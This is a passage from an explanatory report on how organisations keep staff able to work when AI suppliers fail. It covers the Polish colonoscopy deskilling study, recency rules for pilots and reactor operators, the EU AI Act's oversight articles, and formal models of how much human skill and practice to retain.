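A surge of displaced users could produce the same result even if the suppliers share nothing. If three suppliers have equal numbers of users and one fails, each of the others gets 50% more requests when everyone switches. If two fail, the third gets three times its normal load. A firm that depends on its second supplier should therefore ask for reserved capacity in the contract and expect to pay for it.

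A government order could also affect several suppliers at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the standard behind the June order, if applied to the whole industry, would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but a European bank that rents both its models from American companies would still have reason to worry about a broader order. The bank could keep a smaller model on its own computers. That model would be weaker than the best rented ones but would keep running if a supplier switched its models off.

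A customer needs to know what its suppliers depend on to judge whether they could fail together. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies can't estimate the chance of another joint failure when suppliers don't explain the last one. A firm that can't find out what its suppliers depend on should assume some of those dependencies are shared and keep enough people for its most urgent work.

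Backup staff can work without the AI supplier only if their tools can too. A support agent who looks up the refund policy with the supplier's AI search tool, or receives calls through its AI phone menu, may be unable to help customers when the supplier's services are down. When a firm rehearses an outage, it should therefore switch off every service from that supplier, including the ones its staff use.

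## Whether staff who work with AI can still work without it

A bank can count the agents it keeps in case its AI assistant fails, but finding out whether they can still do the job unaided requires switching the AI off and measuring their work. Four clinics in Poland did this during a medical trial, and Gan and Gan consider the results the closest available evidence on this question.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

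In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools mark suspected growths in the camera picture. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

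*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI help in the periods about three months before and after four clinics introduced an AI tool. The clinics introduced it in November and December 2021. After that, the equipment automatically turned the tool on for some days and off for others, so the date determined whether a patient's examination had AI help. The researchers excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

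Before the tool was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the tool off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

The change varied widely between clinics. Each clinic's later figures are its totals minus its earlier counts, and the changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

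| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, tool off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Most of the fall happened at clinics 1 and 3, which started with the highest rates. A clinic that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The rate also fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% was small enough to be chance.

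The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate as before, about six per 100 examinations. They may therefore have missed mostly the less dangerous growths, but the total of about 90 advanced adenomas is too small to be sure.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, these doctors remained a good backup crew. With the tool on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. If it had broken down, they would have found them in 22.4%, which is nearly nine-tenths of the rate with the tool and about four-fifths of their own rate before AI.

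An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described two sides of the argument about this loss of skill. One is "who cares if more cancer is identified". The other is that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The first argument does not apply to these clinics, because the detection rate with AI was lower than the doctors' rate before they had it.

### Different patients, more work or less effort

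Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

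The extra 587 patients made up 42% of the later total. If the doctors were as good as ever and these patients alone lowered the detection rate, a rough calculation suggests that only about 14% of them would have had an adenoma that a doctor could find, half the usual share. That is close to the rate for patients under 60 in the study. But the median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the share of men, who have more adenomas, went up, so age and sex can't account for the lower detection rate. The extra patients would have to have been healthier in some way that the records don't show, which is possible, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

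Extra work is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the doctors' total workload may hardly have changed. They did 74% more of the examinations the study counted, but these may have replaced screening examinations it did not count. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so they could not check whether anyone had hurried.

The results with the tool on suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. In an earlier randomised trial, the same tool had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. If they had lost only the ability to work without AI, their results with it should not have fallen. Healthier patients, or doctors who paid less attention every day, would lower detection rates both with and without the tool. The difference between 28.4% and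 25.3% could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues take these figures to suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it for comparison have already become worse through using it on other days.

Reduced effort is the hardest explanation to separate from lost skill. The doctors knew when the tool was off, and they may have looked less carefully because they were used to being prompted. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

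An organisation should care whether the doctors changed their habits or lost a skill, because the remedies differ. Doctors who have stopped looking carefully may start again as soon as someone tells them the tool is off and the results matter, but doctors who have lost a skill need retraining. The timing fits a change of habit better, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided during the second period. The researchers also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to dismiss the possibility that skills had drifted for other reasons, but it also counts against deskilling.

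### The letters, the reply and the correction

The journal printed letters about the study in December 2025. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They think doctors may practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular periods with it off. The study did not measure the other tasks, so it can't confirm that doctors had shifted their attention.

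Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel worried that doctors who use AI wait for a mark on the screen instead of searching systematically, and that trainees may never learn to search well. They also pointed out that the study's detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a type of flat growth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the loss could be larger for these growths, since finding them takes more mental effort.

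The reply was more cautious than the original paper. Its three authors described their work as a way of generating hypotheses and called for clinical studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

The journal also corrected the paper. According to Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, the correction restored the reason for the examination to the statistical adjustment. With that reason included, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction of AI, with an interval from 11% to 47%. This does little to settle the question about the patients, because the analysis sorts reasons into only two groups, alarm symptoms and everything else, and the second group includes all the patients whose reason was unknown. Bauer, who needed a rate of skill loss for an economic model, took the study as a sign that the rate is high but did not derive a number from it.

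Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal" for examinations with AI. Doctors can learn from a tool that keeps showing them growths they would have missed, so improvement is as plausible as decline. For a backup crew, though, the relevant result is performance with the tool off.

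A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then testing both groups unaided. Testing them over the same weeks would mean they faced the same waiting lists and workload. Each group would need about 820 unaided examinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

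### Skills that people never acquire

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but a recruit who has used AI from the first day may never have learned the skill that an employer expects them to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin tested how AI affects learning in a 2026 experiment with programmers who had to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided.

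Gan and Gan report that the results differed with how people used the AI. That makes sense, since a learner who asks why their own code fails has to think about the problem, while one who asks for finished code does not. Banning AI for beginners may therefore be unnecessary if they can use it in a way that still makes them do the reasoning. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Other organisations ask staff to commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's, or to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it.

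Singh and colleagues also describe a study by Bastani and colleagues of high school students. Students with an AI tutor that had no safeguards solved more practice problems than their classmates. When the researchers took the tutor away, those students scored lower than classmates who had never had it. A manager who looked only at the practice results would have concluded that the students with the tutor were learning more.

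Neither experiment shows what happens to experts. Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new, and programmers who had known the library for ten years might have lost nothing by using AI for a few months. The colonoscopy study included no trainees, so it can't show how they would have done.

Staff who have lost a skill once knew what good work looked like and may recover with a short refresher, but those who never learned it need the original training, including the ordinary cases that AI now handles. When recruits never learn the skill, the shortage appears later, once the experienced staff retire, as Bainbridge warned. To detect it before then, the employer has to report recent recruits' results separately.

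### What pilots kept and what they lost

Researchers have studied automation's effect on pilots for longer. According to Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and reported in 2014 that their hand control of the aircraft had lasted better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and deciding what to do next. Research on other tasks also shows that mental skills fade faster than physical ones when people don't use them.

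This is a problem for offices, where almost all the work is mental. It also means a backup crew can seem more capable than it is, because a pilot who lands smoothly, or a loan officer who fills in the old form quickly, may still be slow to notice that something is wrong.

Recent practice helps. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The researchers did not randomly assign how much the pilots practised, so better pilots may have chosen to fly by hand more often. Still, an employer that relies on its veterans' long careers has reason to check how much they have practised recently.

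### Rules that require a minimum of practice

Two American regulators legally require reactor operators and airline pilots to have recent practice. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who lapse must retrain under supervision. The minimum is only 56 or 60 hours, depending on shift length, or a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

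Counts like these are easy to check and hard to dispute. They also rule out the worst case, in which someone who has not done the job for a year has to do it in an emergency. But they measure attendance or repetition rather than ability. Three landings in calm weather are weak evidence of how a pilot would cope with failed instruments, and a reactor operator can complete the required shifts without dealing with a fault.

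The colonoscopy study shows that staff can meet a minimum count of unaided work and still perform worse. The doctors' detection rate fell in the second period, even though they did an average of 34 unaided examinations each and most would easily have met a rule requiring three.

The nuclear rules also require operators to take a yearly operating test and to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. This covers some of the rare faults that operators do not meet on ordinary shifts.

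American aviation has had more trouble maintaining the skills pilots use between take-off and landing. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. The agency had also not arranged to test whether the extra practice improved their skills.

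A few dozen examinations are too few to measure how well one doctor detects adenomas without AI. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could score anywhere from about 13% to 43% over 34 examinations by chance. Measuring the rate to within six points would take about 220 unaided examinations, or about a year and a half at the Polish doctors' pace. A better test would be to show all of a hospital's doctors the same recordings with known adenomas, although this would not test how they handle the camera.

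A hospital that used both methods could also tell whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. People try hard in a test they know about, so the recordings would show what the doctors can do, while ordinary days with the tool off would show what they normally do. If results fall on ordinary days but not in the test, the doctors need reminding more than retraining. How much practice is worth paying for depends on how fast the skill fades and how often anyone will need it.

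### What the EU asks of people who oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum number of shifts or cases that staff must work without AI. Gan and Gan point out that it also does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage while part of the system is unavailable.

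The vague wording is reasonable because the same two articles apply to many kinds of work, and no single count would suit both a radiologist and a recruiter, whereas the regulators of reactors and airliners each deal with one well-understood job. But an employer could read Article 26 as satisfied by a training certificate from the year it installed the system, when its staff still did the work by hand.

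Awareness of automation bias may also achieve less than the Act's drafters hoped. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Bauer cites, inexperienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

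The two articles are mainly about overseeing an AI system, which is a different task from doing its work. A loan officer may be good at spotting odd AI recommendations but unable to assess forty applications a day without them. Regulators could let employers choose the training and still ask for evidence that staff can work without the AI, such as the results of a yearly test with it turned off. The employer would set a target for the errors its staff must catch unaided, and the regulator could compare the results with that target.

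## Formal models of how much human skill to keep

An employer that tests its staff without AI still has to decide how skilled they need to be and how much output to give up for practice. Three theoretical papers from 2026 offer ways to calculate this. Singh and colleagues work out how much practice a profit-seeking firm gives its workers, and Gan and Gan do the same for staff who check work for errors. Bauer calculates how much practice keeps a skill from fading. Most of their numbers are examples, so the papers are more useful for deciding whether to increase or reduce practice than for setting a budget.

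### Giving up output now for skill later

Singh and colleagues pair each worker with an AI system and describe the pair with four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *s* is the worker's skill, the share of a standard workload that the worker completes correctly alone.
- α (alpha) is the AI's capability, the share that it completes correctly when it works.
- π (pi) is the probability that the AI fails, so its reliability is 1 − π.
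- *h* is engagement, the share of the work that still goes through the worker.

The share of the workload that the pair can expect to complete correctly is

$$(1-\pi)\,[\alpha + \delta h\,(s-\alpha)] + \pi s.$$

When the AI works, engagement moves the result closer to the worker's own standard, and δ (delta) determines how much. When the AI fails, the worker does everything alone, which gives the formula's last term, π*s*. For the workers in this model, *s* is below α, so engagement lowers today's output.

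A single score for an AI system's quality would hide the difference between capability and reliability. Suppose one system completes 90% of its work correctly when it is running but fails 10% of the time, while another completes 82% correctly but fails 1% of the time. Without human backup, each completes about 81% of the workload, but people have to take over from the first ten times as often.

Engagement also changes the worker's skill in the next period:

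$$s_{\text{next}} = s + (1-\pi)\,[\varphi\pi h - \gamma(1-h)]\,(\alpha - s).$$

Here φ is the rate at which engaged workers learn and γ is the rate at which workers lose skill while the AI does the job. The amount learned depends on π(1 − π), which is largest when the AI fails half the time. Singh and colleagues reason that workers need both failures to practise on and a working AI to learn from.

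One numerical example uses a rather poor AI system with a capability of 0.5 in the first period. It fails 45% of the time in that period and 35% of the time in the second. The other values are δ = 0.05, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. If a worker with a skill of 0.2 is fully engaged, the firm loses 0.825 tasks in every 100 in the first period, but the worker's skill rises to 0.24 instead of falling to 0.15. The worker is alone 35% of the time in the second period, so the firm then gains about 3 tasks in every 100. Engagement is still worthwhile after the firm pays the more skilled worker a higher wage.

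If the firm expects the AI to fail only 10% of the time in the second period, the same skill adds 0.866 tasks. After a 5% discount for the delay, that is 0.823, slightly less than the 0.825 the firm would give up, so it leaves all the work to the AI.

### Why the least skilled workers get the practice

In this model, a firm wants each worker to reach a target skill level but not exceed it. An extra unit of skill adds the same output during a failure whichever worker has it, but Singh and colleagues assume that wages rise faster at higher skill levels, so that unit costs more in a worker who is already skilled. With their example values, the target is about 0.25. The firm fully engages workers who start below about 0.22, partly engages those between 0.22 and 0.29, and lets the rest lose skill.

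They also argue, correctly, that weaker workers learn more from the same engagement because they have a bigger gap to close. But the output lost through engagement grows with the same gap, so building one unit of skill loses the same amount of output for every worker. Which workers the firm engages therefore depends on the shape of the wage curve. If wages rose in a straight line with skill, the firm would engage all of these workers fully or none of them.

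The result also depends on each worker covering only their own task, as in a company where every programmer has an AI assistant and has to work alone when it stops. A robotaxi company or a contact centre can instead have a few people cover for many machines, and would probably want its best people in that small team.

The AI's future capability doesn't affect this firm's decision. The firm has no later need to prepare for in the second period, so it engages nobody then, and the worker's skill matters only if the AI fails. How much the worker can do during a failure doesn't depend on how well the AI works when it is running.

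### When workers can change jobs

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both pay the same market wage for a given skill, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. Workers prefer those jobs because skill raises their later wages.

This gives firms a reason to engage workers whose skill is just below the AI's. Engaging them reduces output only slightly because the gap is small, and extra skill adds more to their future pay than to a beginner's. If workers respond strongly enough to what a job teaches, practice can shift from the least skilled towards the most skilled. But the firm earns less from each highly paid worker, so engagement may peak slightly below the AI's level. The proof covers only the upper part of the range of workers below the AI's level, about 73% of that range in one of the paper's calibrations.

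The firm may keep a core of people in good enough practice to serve as a backup crew, but it does so for recruitment and may neglect the people who would cope worst in a failure.

If workers care little about what a job teaches, competition instead usually reduces the practice firms offer, and never increases it, because a firm that pays for practice may lose the trained worker to its rival. Gary Becker made this argument about general training in 1962. In one of the new paper's examples, one firm engages its workers fully while its otherwise identical rival doesn't engage them at all. The rival earns 7.732 per worker, compared with the first firm's 7.465, because it can later hire people whose training it did not pay for.

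Competition for staff also makes the AI's capability affect engagement. A more capable AI leaves workers more to learn, so competing firms engage them more. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In the paper's example, engagement is highest when the AI fails about half the time. No firm would give such an AI much responsibility, and in the same example, making an AI that usually works more reliable reduces engagement.

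The assumption of equal wages is strong, since a firm could pay more instead of offering practice. Singh and colleagues also allowed a bonus above the market wage and report that their main results still held in a numerical study.

### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan consider staff who look for errors alongside an automated checker. They measure the ability to tell faulty work from sound work with *d′*, a standard index from the psychology of detection that is zero for someone who is guessing. If several sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

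$$d'^2 = B + K + G.$$

*B* is what people can detect without special training, *K* is what their trained skill adds, and *G* is what the checker adds. If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound items, they detect a share Φ(*d′* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The paper simulates organisations that are identical except for their checkers. Each organisation chooses how much practice and training to provide, minimising the total of their cost and the full harm from missed errors. The table shows two of these organisations after the checker has worked for a long time.

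| Simulated outcome | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Trained skill, *K* | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Untrained ability, *B* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Checker's contribution, *G* | 2.25 | 16 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

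With the better checker working, the staff detect 99.3% of errors (*d′*² = 16.73, *d′* = 4.09). When the checker fails, they detect 21.5% (*d′*² = 0.73, *d′* = 0.85). People with no special training would detect 12.6%, so the organisation has kept almost none of its trained skill.

In the simulation, skill was allowed to decline because more of it hardly improved detection while the better checker was working. Starting from a skill level of *K* = 0.48, one more unit raises detection by about 10 percentage points with the less informative checker but by only 0.2 points with the better one, and practice costs the same with either. During a failure, the extra unit would add about 16 points, but failures are too rare in the simulation to justify the cost.

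In Singh and colleagues' model, skill protects the firm only when the AI fails, and a more capable AI does not by itself make the reserve less valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, people also catch errors while the checker works, and a better checker reduces the value of that work. Singh and colleagues' model better fits a backup driver who does nothing until the vehicle fails, while Gan and Gan's better fits a doctor who reads scans alongside an AI. Gan and Gan's result may not hold for tools that make an expert's judgment more useful.

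Over a long run that includes checker failures, the organisation with the more informative checker still misses fewer errors on average, 8.8% against 15.0% for the organisation with the less informative one. During failures alone, it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. It misses the most at the start of a failure and fewer as it retrains its staff, so its miss rate is higher in short failures than in long ones.

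The better checker would still cost less overall if the organisation had to keep a minimum level of human skill. Suppose it must always be able to detect half of all errors without the checker. If skill starts at the same level in both cases, this requirement raises the cost with the better checker from 0.701 to 0.807 a period in the model's units. With the less informative checker, the organisation already meets the requirement, but the cost is 1.835 a period.

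The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If staff flag 20% of sound items instead of 5%, the share of faulty items they catch at the start of the failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training. The organisation would need time to re-examine or delay four times as many sound items.

### How much skill to hold before a failure

A minimum standard has to last until new training takes effect. Let *K*\* be the skill that the standard requires, *q* the share of skill that survives from one period to the next, and *L* the number of periods before new training counts (here a delay rather than a financial loss). The starting skill must be at least

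$$K_{\text{start}} = \frac{K^*}{q^{\,L-1}}.$$

Gan and Gan set *K*\* at 1, *q* at 0.9 and *L* at 4. The exponent is 3 because the first decision comes as soon as the checker fails, before any more skill has faded. The staff make four decisions before the new training counts, with a 10% loss between each one and the next:

| Decision after the checker fails | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
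| 1 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The required start is therefore 1/0.9³ = 1.372. If a full period passed before the first decision, there would be four losses and the required start would be 1/0.9⁴ = 1.524. An organisation using this formula should check which timing matches its own work.

These units do not translate directly into errors caught. Suppose a team detects 50% of errors without the checker and loses 10% of its trained skill each period. By the fourth decision, it would have lost 27% of that skill and would detect about 41% of errors, a drop of 9 percentage points.

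The starting skill required rises steeply as the delay gets longer. At the same loss rate, a delay of ten periods would require about 2.6 times the minimum. The organisation needs less if trainees are already due to finish, if outside experts can arrive sooner, or if working by hand during the failure keeps people in practice.

### How much practice keeps a skill steady

Bauer uses the skill equation of Singh and colleagues, who first derived the minimum below. A worker's skill holds steady when learning equals loss:

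$$\varphi\pi h = \gamma(1-h).$$

Collecting the terms in *h* gives the smallest share of the work that a person must do:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}.$$

As the AI fails less often, π falls and the minimum rises towards 1. People lose skill whenever the AI does the job, but in this equation they learn only from its failures. If failures become rarer, people learn less from each engaged hour, so they need more of those hours.

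For radiology, Bauer uses γ = 0.45 and φ = 0.40. With a failure rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.45/(0.04 + 0.45), or 0.92. With a failure rate of 1%, it is 0.45/(0.004 + 0.45), or 0.99. Bauer concludes that a radiology department should have people read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the AI. The readers could still consult the AI afterwards, but the department would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

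This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about learning. A radiologist who carefully checks a correct AI reading may learn something too. Bauer allows for this in a variant where checking correct output teaches a fraction κ (kappa) as much as dealing with a failure:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\,[\kappa+\pi(1-\kappa)]+\gamma}.$$

Practice drills would weaken the result further, because an employer can schedule simulated failures even when real ones are rare. If drills restore skill at a rate *D*, in the same units as γ, the minimum in the original version becomes (γ − *D*)/(φπ + γ). Bauer's paper does not include this extension, which follows from adding *D* to the learning side of the equation.

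| AI failure rate | Learning only from failures | Checking correct output teaches half as much (κ = 0.5) | Learning from failures, plus drills that offset half the loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The minimum still rises as the AI improves, but much less steeply if people can learn from correct output. Drills that restored skill as fast as people lost it would bring the minimum to zero. Bauer thinks κ is probably low, because inexperienced readers judge images badly when an AI suggestion misleads them. This evidence is indirect, because misreading one image doesn't show that people learn nothing from checking many.

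Comparing occupations can also mislead. Bauer contrasts radiology's minimum of 0.92 with 0.75 for software, where the assumed failure rate is 30%. But γ and φ also differ between the two, and a 30% failure rate with radiology's values would give 0.79. Auditing has the same minimum as software, although its assumed failure rate is 20%.

Bauer is the founder and managing director of Aegis Compliance and Strategies, an advisory firm in Estonia, and declares this in the paper. Such a firm could gain from clients who worry about their fallback skills. This interest matters less for the formula, which anyone can check by hand, than for the values chosen for it and the advice drawn from them.

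### Whether clients can see the skill

Most of Bauer's paper is about how clients can tell which firms could still cope without AI. If AI makes every firm's ordinary work look equally good, clients cannot judge by that work, which affects whether a firm has any reason to pay for all this practice. Bauer suggests that a firm could show its skill by accepting more liability.

In an invented example, two firms each handle 10,000 cases a year. The AI fails in 1% of them, and clients can prove half of the failures that staff don't fix. A firm that promises compensation pays 50,000 for each proven failure. It expects to pay 250,000 a year if its staff fix 90% of the failures, and 1.5 million if they fix 40%, so the firm with the weaker staff would find it expensive to match the other's promise.

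Bauer finds that this works only under some legal and financial conditions. For example, it fails when a shared insurance pool charges every provider the same, because the skilled provider no longer pays less. Clients also learn little about a firm's staff from actual contracts, because almost every firm makes the same promise. In a benchmark of 16,140 signed business-software agreements that Bauer cites, 99% limited liability to a multiple of the fees, and 96% of those set the multiple at one.

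### Where the assumptions differ

| | Singh and colleagues | Gan and Gan | Bauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When skill protects against failure | When the AI fails | All the time, but more when the checker fails | When the AI fails |
| How people learn | Engaged work with an AI that sometimes fails | Practice and separate training, with a delay | Failures only, in the main version |
| How people lose skill | In proportion to how far they are below the AI | A fixed share of what they have | As in Singh and colleagues |
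| What the calculation finds | The most profitable engagement over two periods | The cheapest mix of upkeep and errors over the long run | The engagement that holds skill steady |

The assumptions about skill loss lead to opposite predictions for experts. Singh and colleagues assume that a worker better than the AI keeps all their skill without practice, and in their equation a worker almost as good as the AI loses almost none. In Gan and Gan's model, the most skilled people have the most to lose. Bainbridge's concern about experienced operators fits Gan and Gan's assumption better. So does the fall in unaided detection among experienced doctors in Poland, if that fall was a real loss of skill.

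Singh and colleagues also assume that employing every worker is profitable, so the firm in their model never considers dismissing anyone. Their model counts the output lost to practice, while the simple rule for valuing a backup crew also counts the wages of people the organisation might not otherwise employ. A firm could find practice worthwhile for staff it already needs but not want to hire a separate crew.

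### Why the best policy can keep no reserve

Bauer's minimum shows what it would take to preserve a skill, but a firm may do better to let the skill go. In Singh and colleagues' example, the firm stopped all engagement once it expected the AI to fail only 10% of the time. Where extra skill adds almost nothing to the wages of the least skilled, as in that example, the firm engages nobody if

$$\pi_2 \le \frac{\delta}{\beta(\varphi\pi_1+\gamma)}.$$

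The subscripts mark the two periods, and β (beta), set at 0.95, is the value today of one unit of money next period. Revenue per task does not appear because the model measures both the cost of practice and the damage from a failure as numbers of ordinary tasks. In this model, a firm that has a failure loses only the work it couldn't do. If each undone task cost ten times its usual revenue, perhaps because customers left or someone was hurt, the threshold would fall from about 10% to about 1%.

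The number of periods in the model also matters, because a skill that benefits the firm for many years would justify more practice than one it can use in only one later period.

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model looks further ahead but can still choose to keep no human skill. When failures occur in 20% of periods and the organisation uses the middle checker (between the two in the table), it never pays for training or practice if it bears less than 6.1% of the harm from missed errors. If the failures come in long spells, this threshold falls to 3.4%, because skill built during a failure is more likely to be useful in the next period. Even an organisation that bears all the harm drops routine practice when its checker is good enough, as the 21.5% result shows.

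These policies are optimal only for average costs, and they assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. Gan and Gan warn that a change in the underlying system might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, which would make the calculated reserve too small. None of the three models includes a crew that has to cover many failed machines at once. That was the main difficulty in San Francisco, and it would make a given level of individual skill less useful.

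### Scoring one role at a time

The scoring protocol of Rodríguez Arias and colleagues does not require an estimate of how fast skill decays. It applies five tests to a role in order. The first requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four each require a score below 0.70 on one risk: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, regulation and loss of trust. If the role fails either of the first two risk tests, a person keeps the job. If it fails on regulation, the AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails on trust, the AI assists a person who decides.

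Finally, the protocol takes a weighted average of the four risks and requires supervision at 0.60 or more. This catches a role that scores 0.65 on all four and would otherwise pass. A British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 on regulation, so it would keep a human supervisor even if it passed on resilience, but that supervisor might be unable to process the loans if the AI stopped.

The protocol also projects the scores up to five years ahead, in a way that conflicts with the formal models. It lowers the resilience risk by 0.02 a year on the grounds that AI is becoming more reliable, so a role that scores 0.75 today would pass in three years. But in Bauer's calculation, greater reliability makes the backup skill harder to maintain, so people might be less able to take over when the protocol allows the firm to automate their role.

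It partly accounts for this elsewhere by raising the knowledge risk by 0.03 a year. A senior role with a knowledge risk of 0.56 now would reach 0.71 after five years and fail that test. But if the firm automated the role in the meantime, its staff could already have lost much of the knowledge the test is supposed to protect.

A separate warning appears for a whole process when automated steps take up at least 80% of its working time, unless a regulator requires a person somewhere in the process. That exception is hard to justify on grounds of resilience, because a person who reviews one step may know nothing about the others.

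### What researchers have measured

The best-supported values are some of the AI failure rates. Bauer sets the rate for legal research at 25%, based on a study that found false information in 17% of answers from one commercial tool and 33% from another. The 30% rate for software is supported by studies that found security weaknesses in about 27% to 39% of AI-generated code. These are errors that someone has to notice, so they give little indication of how often a firm would lose the AI altogether. Bauer cites no study for the 10% failure rate in radiology.

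The rates of learning and loss have much weaker support. Bauer bases the loss rate for software partly on falling employment among young workers, which measures hiring rather than skill. The loss rate for radiology draws on the disputed colonoscopy study, and the paper lists no source for the learning rate φ in any occupation. Bauer calls the values orders of magnitude rather than estimates. Radiology's minimum stays between 0.85 and 0.94 if the loss rate is halved or raised by half, but the unmeasured κ could move it much further.

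Gan and Gan simulated all their detection rates, and they call the 10% loss and the length of a period hypothetical. Singh and colleagues also use illustrative values in their examples, and the weights in the role-by-role protocol are expert judgments.

An organisation could measure many of these quantities itself. Singh and colleagues suggest giving workers some tasks without AI to measure their skill, then repeating the test after periods of high and low engagement to estimate γ and φ. Gan and Gan propose mixing known errors into correct items and scoring people with and without the checker. Training records would show the delay *L*.

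The loss rate is the hardest to estimate. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items would give a standard error of about 0.8 in *d′*² for the organisation with their middle checker. Its *d′*² would fall by only about 0.37 in a period without practice, so two tests one period apart could easily show an improvement while its staff were getting worse. To detect the decline reliably, the organisation would have to pool results from many people, use far more test items or wait several periods between tests.
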